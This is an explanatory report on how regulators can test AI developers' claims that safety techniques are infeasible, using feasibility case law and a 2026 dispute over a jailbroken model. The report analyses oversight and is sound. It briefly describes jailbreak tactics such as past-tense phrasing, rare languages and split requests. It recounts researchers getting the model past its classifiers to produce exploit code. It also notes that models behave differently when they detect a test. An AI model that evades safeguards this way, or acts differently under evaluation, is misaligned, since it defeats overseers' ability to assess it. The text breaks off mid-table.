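# How government bodies can independently estimate which AI safety techniques are technically feasible

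## What an infeasibility claim is and why agencies struggle to check one

An infeasibility claim is a company's statement that it cannot meet a proposed safety requirement, or could meet it only at an unacceptable cost. Regulators of cars, factories and chemicals have heard such claims for decades. AI developers now make them about safeguards, the measures that keep people from misusing a model or keep the model itself from doing harm.

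Suppose an agency drafts a rule that a chatbot must withhold practical help with biological weapons, even from users who try hard to get it. The developer answers that nobody knows how to do this reliably, or that the safeguard would make the product too expensive to run. The agency may suspect that this is a bargaining tactic, but it has little evidence for testing the claim because the developer holds the model, employs the engineers who have tried the technique, and keeps the financial records.

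The wording of an infeasibility claim can matter a great deal. After the US government ordered the suspension of the model Claude Fable 5 for foreign nationals in June 2026, its developer, Anthropic, replied in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that perfect resistance to jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) was probably "not currently possible" for anyone. That may well be right, but an agency could set a lower standard, for instance that a jailbreak should take an expert several weeks. Whether developers can meet that standard is a separate question.

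### The safety techniques in dispute

Refusal training teaches a model, through many examples and corrections, to decline harmful requests. Anthropic trains its Claude models to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes how users have got around refusal training by phrasing a request in the past tense, writing it in a language that is scarce in the training data, or splitting it into pieces that each look harmless. Developers then train the model to resist the attacks they know about, and attackers find new ones.

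A classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the model, that screens requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are an example. Screening uses computing power, and a classifier sometimes blocks a harmless request, an error called a false positive.

Data filtering happens much earlier. The developer removes dangerous material from the text before the model learns from it. A company worried about biological weapons might leave out certain virology papers, so that a jailbreak would expose little dangerous knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering works better against whole fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. They also report that filters make mistakes on datasets this large, that the internet's many languages add to the problem, and that whether a text is harmful often depends on context.

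Usage monitoring means watching what customers do with a model after release and cutting off those who misuse it. Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days on Fable 5 partly for this reason, and says the policy has real downsides with customers. Someone who spreads a harmful task over several innocent-looking conversations is hard to catch this way, and strict enforcement can shut out researchers who probe models in good faith.

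Testing a model before release lets the developer, and any government with access, learn how well the other safeguards hold, but it does not protect anyone by itself. Anthropic writes that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own teams spent a total of thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. A clean result is weaker evidence than it used to be, because models have become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it.

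Developers increasingly use several of these techniques at once. A developer objecting to a draft rule can truthfully say that no single safeguard reaches the required level, even though a combination of three or four might.

### Five things "infeasible" can mean

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) defines technical feasibility as the availability of "consensus technical and engineering solutions" for carrying out a proposal. This definition is demanding, because a technique that one company uses every day would fail it if engineers elsewhere disputed the technique. An oversight body can work more easily with the narrower question of whether a technique can reach a stated level of protection in a stated product by a stated date. A developer who answers no may mean any of five things, and may mix them all in one letter.

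The developer may mean that **no method exists**, which is sometimes true. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed AI policy documents from the EU, the US and China and found several that relied on tools that did not exist at the time. For example, US and Chinese documents called for the protection of personal data, but no robust method could stop a language model from leaking such data under hostile prompting. EU and US rules required companies to report the training of very large models, but the authorities had no way to verify whether a company was training one. Such claims can become outdated. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues list hardware-based monitoring among the available safeguards, but warn that it cannot catch every kind of threat and that some versions need special chips.

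More often, a method exists but does not work well enough. Watermarking is the usual example. The developer hides a faint pattern in AI-generated text or images so that others can recognise their origin. Guha and colleagues called its reliability heavily disputed in 2024, particularly for text, and people can still remove or forge watermarks. Whether that makes watermarking infeasible depends on its purpose. A mark that survives ordinary copying may be good enough to trace how AI images spread but useless against a determined forger. Sometimes experts cannot even agree on a measure. Fairness has several mathematical definitions, some of which no system can satisfy at the same time, so if a rule demands fairness without defining it, both sides can claim to be right.

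The third meaning is that the technique **is too expensive or makes the system too much less useful**. Constitutional Classifiers illustrate both problems and how quickly they can change. The first reasonably practical version raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that such burdens had limited its prospects in real products. Their successor refused 0.05% of real traffic and needed a fortieth of the computing power of their own baseline. That baseline was sturdier and more expensive than the original design, so dividing the 23.7% by 40 would not give the successor's added computing cost. Still, an objection on either ground that was fair in February 2025 was much weaker by January 2026. All of these figures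 come from the company that built the system.

Cost is a matter of economic feasibility, meaning whether the companies under a rule can afford to comply. Whether the rule's benefits exceed its cost is a separate question, because companies may be able to afford a safeguard that does too little good to justify the expense, or be ruined by one whose benefits to society exceed its cost.

A developer may also claim that the technique **cannot be ready in time**. A developer can add a classifier to a finished model, but filtering the training data means training a new model, and the leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A requirement to filter data may therefore be impossible to meet for a product due next month but manageable for the one after it.

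Finally, a requirement may **suit large firms but not small ones or open-weight developers**. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model's parameters, then run the model without the developer's classifier or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall it. A rule that requires monitoring of use is therefore routine for a company that runs its model on its own servers but close to impossible for one that releases the weights. The effects of filtering training data remain in the model after download, and Bengio and colleagues consider filtering promising for making open-weight models harder to tamper with. Small companies struggle for a different reason, because they spread the fixed costs of compliance over fewer customers. Reuel and colleagues warned that badly designed registration, disclosure and approval rules could favour large established firms. A big developer's announcement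 that it can live with a proposal is therefore decent evidence about that developer but shows very little about its smaller competitors, and the big developer may not mind if they struggle.

In practice, a proposal can be called infeasible in several senses at once. Guha and colleagues discuss the proposal that every AI system should explain its predictions. Existing methods struggle to explain the most advanced systems, specialists disagree about which methods are sound, and an explainable system may be less accurate. An agency that commissioned research only on the explanation methods could resolve the first objection and still face the other two.

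### What the developer knows and the agency does not

Information asymmetry here means that the developer knows more than the agency about what its systems can do and what it would cost to change them. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers know which data they used, which safety problems came up, and how the model did in internal tests, much of which they never publish. They add that the leading companies run internal systems more capable than anything outsiders can use.

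An agency that doubts a developer's result can rarely repeat the experiment, as outsiders can in most sciences, because it is too expensive. The cost of developing the most advanced models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. An agency can try a safeguard on a smaller model, but the developer can reply that the result will not carry over to the large one, and the agency will struggle to tell whether that is an excuse.

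Companies have good reasons for secrecy. It protects their intellectual property and their lead over competitors, and publishing the details of a safeguard can help people break it. But secrecy can also hide things a company would rather not discuss, such as training on copyrighted material without a licence, and outsiders cannot tell the difference.

Developers have a motive to exaggerate, because a company that spends time on risk reduction can lose customers to one that releases sooner, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on other people. But developers also run into obstacles that outside researchers may never see, so agencies should not discount everything they say. For example, Anthropic reported that an early prototype of Constitutional Classifiers had withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful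 tasks. An outside laboratory with only those results might have judged the technique ready. However, the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power, and Anthropic had to rework it before it was a plausible product. A developer who told a regulator at that stage that the technique worked but could not be released would have been telling the truth.

Developers do not know some of what the agency wants to know. Engineers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and they cannot yet give the numerical guarantees that regulators expect of a mature industry. Handing over documents does not help much with this. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that oversight assumes an overseer who can evaluate the system. He argues that even full access to the parameters and training records of the most advanced models does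 not ensure this, since a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Rost offers the wider pattern as a hypothesis, drawn from six cases that he rated alone. Even without that hypothesis, it seems sound to conclude that an agency needs both the developer's records and people who can run experiments and interpret them.

Governments have tended to lack technical staff. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues named this shortage as one cause of rules that required things nobody could deliver, so the agency can also be wrong about what is feasible. If it believes a false claim of infeasibility, the public goes without a protection it could have had. If it rejects a true one, companies face a rule they cannot obey, and may withdraw useful products or comply only on paper. Waiting for certainty does not solve the problem. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems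 change faster than evidence about them accumulates, so policymakers risk acting on too little evidence or acting too late.

### Who can check, and in what order

A few public bodies now have some capacity to check such claims for themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models, often before release, and does its own research on safeguards. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), in November 2026 it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had been asked to report informally to the White House. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of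 general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The US national laboratories have large computers and scientists with security clearances, so they can help with tests that concern weapons.

The work has a natural order for any of these bodies, starting with the law, which settles how much the agency must prove and how much it may leave to the developer. Next, the agency restates the objection as a claim that a test could disprove, specifying a product, a level of protection and a date. It then reviews earlier disputes, in this industry and others, to get a rough idea of how far to trust a forecast of ruin. After that, it finds people who can judge the claim and gets the data they need from the developer. If it demands data before it has anyone to read them, it will mostly get documents it can't interpret. The agency should test the technique before estimating its cost, because the cost doesn't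 matter if the technique doesn't work. Only then can it decide on the level, the deadline and the exceptions.

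## What the law requires an agency to show

How much an agency must prove depends on a few words in the statute behind the rule, such as "feasible" or "reasonably practicable", and on how judges have interpreted them. The agency rarely has to prove that every company can meet a requirement. The statute's wording also helps determine who loses when the evidence is weak.

Much of the detailed case law is American and dates from around 1980, when agencies were tightening limits on cotton dust, lead and diesel soot. The cases concerned factories and cars, but as with AI rules, nobody could know for certain what was possible until companies had tried it.

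### "Capable of being done"

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the US Secretary of Labor to set the limit for a toxic substance that best protects workers' health "to the extent feasible". In 1978 the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used this power to limit cotton dust, which causes a lung disease called byssinosis. OSHA allowed up to 200 micrograms of dust per cubic metre of air in yarn making. The industry wanted a limit of 500, and argued that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between the rule's costs and its benefits.

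In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), five Supreme Court justices rejected that argument. They took "feasible" in its dictionary sense, "capable of being done", and concluded that Congress had already weighed the costs against the benefits when it chose the word, putting workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protecting it unachievable.

OSHA expected about 25% of yarn workers to have at least the mildest grade of byssinosis at the industry's proposed limit, and about 13% at its own limit of 200 micrograms. Because many workers would still fall ill at 200, OSHA had a health reason to go lower, and a union had asked for 100. OSHA refused because it thought the industry was not technically able to reach 100, and it never had to decide whether preventing the additional cases was worth the money.

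A cost-benefit test could have produced a different limit. The Supreme Court considered a hypothetical substance for which cost-benefit analysis supported a limit of 1,000 micrograms and feasibility analysis supported 500. If both tests applied, the agency would always have to choose the weaker limit, and the word "feasible" would have no effect. The majority also observed that Congress has explicitly required cost-benefit comparisons when it wanted them. The Flood Control Act of 1936, for example, supports projects whose benefits exceed their estimated costs. In other statutes, Congress has used the phrase "unreasonable risk" to call for a general balancing of costs and benefits.

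OSHA can still regulate only significant risks, and the majority suggested that it might not be able to require five respirators where one would protect a worker equally well. But under a statute of this kind, a developer's claim that a safeguard costs more than it is worth is not a legal reason to strike down the rule. The agency can concentrate on whether the safeguard works and whether the industry can pay for it. Under an "unreasonable risk" statute, it would also need people who can put a value on the harm avoided.

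### Technical and economic showings

OSHA's lead rule, also from 1978, cut the permitted level of lead in workplace air from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50. Both unions and employers sued, and the case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to national rules. In *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980), the court upheld most of the rule and gave the fullest account of what an agency has to prove about feasibility.

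For technical feasibility, OSHA must show a reasonable possibility that the typical firm can develop and install controls that meet the limit in most of its operations. The rule can therefore stand even if a few firms can't meet the limit, or if typical firms can't meet it in a few operations. The word "develop" means that the technology need not be finished. OSHA can point to equipment that only the most advanced plants use, even if it works there only some of the time, or to a design that engineers could refine and distribute before the deadline. It does not have to name the device that firms will end up buying. It can even set a limit that no plant has ever met, if it has substantial evidence that companies acting vigorously and in good faith can meet it.

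In law, "substantial evidence" means evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate for the conclusion, even if another reasonable person would conclude the opposite. The court checks that the agency has identified its evidence, acknowledged its assumptions and explained why it rejected serious contrary evidence, but it does not settle scientific disputes itself.

The court added that the agency should show that the new controls will significantly reduce exposure even if they miss the limit, so that companies don't spend heavily because of an official's bad guess. A similar condition would make sense for AI. The agency should show that a classifier will make misuse considerably harder even if it falls short of the required resistance to jailbreaks.

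For economic feasibility, OSHA must reasonably estimate the cost of compliance and show that it is unlikely to threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure, though some marginal firms may close. Courts look at profits, at how much of the cost companies can pass on to customers, and at whether the rule would leave too few competitors. The number of competitors could matter in AI, because a rule that only the three richest developers could afford might fail the test even if most customers never noticed a difference.

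OSHA had to make both showings industry by industry. It began with a list of 46 industries covering 70,000 workplaces and hired a consultant, then hired another because it was dissatisfied with the first one's report. It gave industries between one and ten years to meet the limit without relying on respirators. The court found the evidence too weak for some industries and sent those findings back to the agency. An AI agency would probably need separate showings for companies that host their own models and companies that release the weights.

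An agency may build its estimate from someone else's figures. In the cotton dust case, OSHA's own contractor estimated that engineering controls in textile mills would cost $1.1 billion, while industry representatives presented an estimate of $543 million. OSHA adopted the lower figure, although it was based on weaker dust limits for some operations than the rule imposed. OSHA argued that the figure was too high in other respects, partly because some mills already met the new limit. It also said that it could not be more precise without data that the industry refused to release. The industry replied that it had handed over its survey of mills with only identifying details removed. According to OSHA, those details included the number of machines, which it needed to correct the estimate.

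The Supreme Court accepted the rough figure because the statute requires only the "best available evidence". The justices held only that the appeals court had not badly misapplied the law in upholding the agency's finding, and did not say they would have made the same finding. Still, a company that withholds its costs will find it hard to complain later that the agency's estimate is crude. But the agency may not guess. According to the D.C. Circuit, an agency that rejects an industry's estimate as too high must say where the error lies and roughly how large it is. In the cotton dust case, the same court had sent the cottonseed oil part of the rule back to OSHA because the agency's economic evidence was inadequate.

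Once OSHA has made both showings, courts presume that the rule is feasible, and the burden of proof moves to the employer. A company can apply for a temporary exemption, which lasts up to a year and, with renewals, up to three. If OSHA cites it for a violation, it can argue that the limit has proved impossible to meet in a particular operation or across the whole industry. The judges required less proof at the outset because employers could seek exemptions and challenge feasibility later. An AI agency whose statute has no exemptions or later review should therefore expect a court to demand more evidence before the rule takes effect.

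The process can be very slow. OSHA published revised reasons for some industries in *Occupational Exposure to Lead* (1981), and ten years later the D.C. Circuit (1991) was considering challenges from six industries to OSHA's feasibility findings. By then the lead rule was 13 years old. If an AI agency lost on feasibility and took even a quarter of that time to repair its findings, it would be writing about models no longer in use.

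### Forecasting a technique that is not ready

Some rules depend on a device that nobody has yet built to the required standard. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited soot from new diesel cars to 0.60 grams per mile from the 1982 model year and 0.20 grams from 1985. It expected carmakers to meet the 1985 limit with the trap-oxidizer, a filter that catches soot in the exhaust and periodically burns it off. Traps needed to last 50,000 miles, but the most durable one reported to the EPA had survived only 12,800 miles of gentle driving. General Motors sued, calling the standard premature. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, also sued because it thought the rule was too weak.

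The court upheld the standard in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1981). Since nobody can calculate when engineers will solve an open design problem, the judges did not ask for proof that the trap would be ready. They asked the EPA to do the following:

1. Answer any theoretical objections to the technique.
2. Identify the major steps that remain.
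3. Give plausible reasons for believing that the industry can complete each step in the time available.

The EPA could easily show that a trap could work in principle, because General Motors did not dispute this and traps had repeatedly burned off soot in experiments. The agency then named the remaining steps, which were to find a durable and efficient filter material, choose a method of burning the soot, and build an automatic control to start the burning. General Motors largely agreed with that list.

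The main dispute was whether a durable filter would be ready in time. The EPA pointed out that many materials trapped soot well when new, and that researchers had made marked progress in the previous 18 months. Few traps had undergone long tests because researchers did not want to pay for such tests until they had solved more basic problems. The EPA could also cite General Motors, which had written that its programme indicated "a possibility of 1985 model year production". The company's prototype already used a microprocessor for a purpose similar to that of the automatic control. The judges found these reasons plausible and did not require the EPA to answer every suggestion that some unknown difficulty might arise.

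The distant deadline also helped the EPA. The agency had allowed two to two and a half years for design and about as long to prepare for production. If progress stalled, it could relax the standard before manufacturers had committed themselves. It had considered 1984 the more likely date for the technology and added a year as a margin for error.

Judges are stricter when an agency says that companies can comply using technology they already have. They ask whether the tests were valid, the conditions representative and the results statistically significant. The EPA lost an earlier case over car emissions, *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*, after it tried to explain away unfavourable industry data. A rule requiring classifiers on hosted chatbots next year would rest on a claim about present performance, so the agency would need good test results.

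A rule that open-weight models must resist harmful retraining by 2030 would rest on a forecast, so the three-part test would fit it better. But the agency would face the serious theoretical objection that anyone with the weights can train the model on the material the developer removed. The agency would have to explain why a safeguard could survive such retraining, or at least make it expensive, before it discussed engineering steps and dates.

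An agency that wins such a case has shown only that its forecast was reasonable at the time. In the lead case, the D.C. Circuit openly accepted the risk that a seemingly feasible standard would later prove impossible to meet.

### What *Loper Bright* changed

Until June 2024, American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court then abolished the practice, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) summarises the change.

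In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court majority said that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies work, still requires courts to defer to agencies on fact-finding and policy. A judge would decide whether "technically feasible" means feasible for the best developer or for the typical one. The agency would determine whether a classifier can stop a given share of attacks, and the judge would review only whether that finding is reasonable and supported by the evidence.

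Lower courts have mostly kept to this division. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Makes Clear Loper Bright Did Not End Deference* (2024) reports a ruling two months later in which the judges still gave "extreme deference" to the EPA's scientific findings about a chemical. An agency can lose even under deferential review. JD Supra's *The 5th Circuit Rejects EPA's Nonattainment Designations in Texas* describes an air quality case in which the judges said that *Loper Bright* had not ended deferential review of facts, but ruled against the EPA anyway.

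Some questions are partly legal and partly technical. In November 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld efficiency standards for furnaces after a dispute over what counts as a "performance characteristic" in the statute. *D.C. Circuit Splits on Application of Loper Bright to Furnace Regulations*, from the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, says the majority read the term broadly and left its application to the Energy Department, partly because the department had relied on scientific data. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court set aside the ruling and sent the case back for reconsideration because the government had changed its position. Bolinder (2026) argues that courts should defer heavily to reasonable agency decisions but must keep that deference separate from the legal question, which some courts have already failed to do.

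An AI agency can partly protect itself in court by defining "feasible" in its findings, setting out the evidence separately, and saying whether the technique would also qualify under the narrower definition that developers are likely to urge. If a judge then rejects the agency's definition, the technical work may still stand.

### "Reasonably practicable" in Britain

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The usual reading of that phrase comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith said that the mine's owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could leave out a precaution only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Coal Board lost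 because it had not shown that they were.

Suppose a guard on a machine costs £70,000, lasts 20 years, and cuts the chance of a death from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 10,000. It prevents 0.0009 × 20 = 0.018 deaths on average. If we value a prevented death at £2 million, the benefit is £36,000, about half the cost. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the guard. Under the British test, the employer must probably install it, because a cost of about twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. If the guard cost £1 million, nearly 28 times the benefit, the employer could refuse. The statute does not specify at what cost between those two figures the employer may start to refuse.

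Under the American workplace test, OSHA could demand even the £1 million guard if the risk was significant and the industry could bear the cost. The burden of proof also differs, because section 40 of the British Act makes an accused employer prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The regulator therefore does not start by proving feasibility for a whole industry. That would suit an AI regulator, since the developer knows its own costs. Estimating the risk would be harder. Accident records show roughly how often a machine kills someone, but nobody has such a record for AI-assisted biological attacks, so the judgment of what is reasonably practicable may depend almost entirely on a guess about a rare disaster.

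### Feasibility in AI laws

The EU's AI Act contains an explicit feasibility test for one technique. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that a machine can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may consider the limitations of different kinds of content, the costs of implementation and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The duty applies from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act that summer, gave systems already on the market a few more months.

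Feasibility limits how well the marking must work, but not the duty to mark. A provider must therefore mark its images even if a determined forger could remove the watermark, but it can argue that nobody knows how to make a mark in short texts equally robust. However, the article counts cost as part of technical feasibility, while American workplace law keeps the two separate. The article also refers to what experts generally acknowledge, so a method that one laboratory has just demonstrated may not count yet, whereas OSHA could have relied on such a method if there was time to develop it.

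Article 50(2) does not specify who must prove that a technique is infeasible. Since providers have to "ensure" that their marking is good enough, a provider with weak marking will presumably have to explain why it could not do better. To rebut that explanation, an authority will need examples of marking that works on the same kind of content at a tolerable cost.

For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies partly on a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework and to model evaluations that are at least state of the art, so methods that were among the best in 2025 may no longer qualify in 2027. To check compliance, the EU AI Office has to find out what the best developers and researchers do now, which is easier than forecasting what they will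 be able to do. However, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that developers themselves decide which changes to a model are "material" enough to require a new assessment.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and due to take effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Neither law sets a feasibility test for safeguards. A developer has little reason to call this duty infeasible, because it writes the framework itself. The state has to show only that the developer broke its own commitments, but even that may be difficult. Kwon and Casper found that both laws require confidential risk summaries but not the underlying test data, and that neither provides for independent verification.

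A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but the governor and legislators later agreed to replace this ban with less strict rules, closer to California's. The ban would probably have led to arguments about costs and benefits, and about whether better safeguards were available.

### The tests compared

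| Test | What has to be shown | Who has to show it | Evidence that has sufficed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace law, technical | The typical firm can probably develop and install controls that meet the limit in most operations | The agency first, then any company seeking relief | Equipment in the most advanced plants, or a credible design with time to refine it |
| US workplace law, economic | Costs are unlikely to threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure | The agency first, then any company seeking relief | An industry estimate that the agency had examined and adopted, despite known gaps |
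| US vehicle emissions, future technology | Answers to theoretical objections, a list of remaining steps, and plausible reasons why each can be finished in time | The agency | Partly successful prototypes, rapid recent progress and a manufacturer's own forecast |
| UK "reasonably practicable" | The cost of a further precaution is grossly disproportionate to the risk | The employer | A comparison of risk and cost for the precaution in question; the Coal Board lost without one |
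| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Marking is as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as is technically feasible, given costs and the state of the art | Probably the provider at first, though the text leaves this open | Too new for court rulings |
| EU code of practice | The safety framework and model evaluations are state of the art | The developers that signed it | Too new for court rulings |
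| California and New York | The developer has published a safety framework and followed it | The state, if it alleges a violation | No feasibility evidence needed |

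## Turning the objection into claims that can be tested

"This cannot be done" leaves out most of what an agency would need in order to check it. Before anyone runs an experiment, the agency should rewrite the objection as one or more statements that evidence could prove wrong. Each statement should name six things:

1. The technique, or the combination of techniques.
2. The level of protection, and how to measure it.
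3. The product, such as a chatbot that the developer runs on its own servers.
4. The cost measure, such as the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks.
5. The date.
6. The class of firm.

Suppose a developer writes that nobody can stop chatbots from helping with cyberattacks. The agency might restate this, using invented figures here, as: "By January 2028, no developer with yearly revenue above $500 million will be able to combine refusal training and classifiers on a hosted chatbot so that a skilled tester needs at least 100 hours to get help with any task on the attached list, while the chatbot blocks fewer than 1 in 200 harmless programming requests."

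One working system would refute the developer's claim. If nobody builds one, the claim gains support but remains unproven, since the people who tried may have lacked time or skill.

The agency should send the restated claim back to the developer and ask whether this is what it meant. The developer's corrections are often the most useful part. A developer who replies that 20 hours would be fine has conceded that the technique works and is now arguing about how high the requirement should be. One who objects only to the figure for harmless requests is arguing about the technique's side effects. If the developer has several objections, the agency should restate each one separately.

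### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over a safeguard without publicly agreeing on what it had to achieve. Most of the details come from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that blocked most requests related to hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

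*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. Jassy then told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, about it and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

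The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. The Commerce Department then ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the following day.

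Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details of the government's concern. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the letter's legal basis, points out that the department relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses without explaining which of those uses the models made possible. Anthropic therefore had no stated level of protection to aim for.

It answered that perfect resistance was probably unachievable, and that if the government recalled a model whenever someone found a narrow jailbreak, the leading developers could hardly release anything new. The argument is sound if the rule is that no jailbreak may ever work. According to press accounts, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, and Herrera and Nolan found that many security experts knew of no way to build them.

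### The government's case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described a narrower demand. He said, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix this particular jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks noted that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. In his view, if the public version was safe only because a barrier separated it from those abilities, a way through the barrier was serious almost by definition.

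Officials also thought Anthropic had been careless. Several people told Fox Business that the government had made clear beforehand that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A person close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said the first call had contained no details. Another told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times without hearing an objection.

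There is a reasonable argument for acting before the evidence was complete. If the barrier had failed, anyone with an account could have used the dangerous abilities while the study continued, whereas the government could quickly reverse a mistaken suspension. That argument supports a short emergency order, but it doesn't establish what a developer must do to get the order lifted.

Amazon's public statement does not help much. A spokesperson said that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

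The quarrel rested on a factual disagreement that someone could have tested. Officials told Fox Business that the workaround had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic said the workaround had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. An agency could test this by collecting tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models cannot, then checking whether the reported workaround gets Fable 5 to do them.

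In its published check, Anthropic instead tested whether weaker models could match what Amazon had obtained from Fable 5. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not unique to Fable 5, but it doesn't show what the technique might have produced against harder targets.

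Some outsiders agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report's contents. About 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, and argued that rival models could review code in a similar way.

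### The narrower requirement that Anthropic met

According to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), Moussouris also wrote that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would only make the model worse for defenders. An agency should treat these as separate claims, because they fared differently.

By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The older Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the classifier blocks. The first claim was wrong if "fixed" means blocking that technique. It may still be right if a meaningful fix must also stop variations of the technique, which the 99% figure does not measure.

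The second claim was better supported. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say by how much. Restated with all six elements, the objection might have read: "By 30 June 2026, Anthropic cannot add a classifier to the hosted version of Fable 5 that blocks 99% of attempts using the reported technique without blocking more than a stated share of harmless coding requests." Every part of that claim can be settled from the public record except whether the share of harmless requests blocked was acceptable.

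Even if a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). In practice the developer may close the account first, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. Still, a requirement should specify whether its percentage refers to single attempts or to attackers with a given amount of time and money.

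According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's announcement does not include a CAISI figure to compare with Anthropic's own. It also omits the number of attempts, the tasks, how long the testers had, and whether they tried variations on Amazon's technique.

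The government did not supply the missing details. In a post reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". In his letter to the company, which Reuters saw and DW summarised, he tied the decision partly to a promise to detect and address security risks proactively. In August, Sexton (2026) observed in *Check Before Launch* that the administration had not explained its decision or outlined which changes had made the model safe.

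It is therefore unclear whether the classifier ended the suspension or promises of cooperation and a better mood on both sides did more. No official has publicly named 99% as the standard. If Anthropic's figures are right, the episode shows that a company could do something quite specific within 18 days while the public argument was about something impossible.

### One requirement at several levels

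"The model must resist jailbreaks" can describe requirements that nobody can meet and others that large developers meet every day.

| What a rule could require of a hosted model | Position in summer 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak ever works | Probably beyond every developer | The view of Anthropic and many outside security experts |
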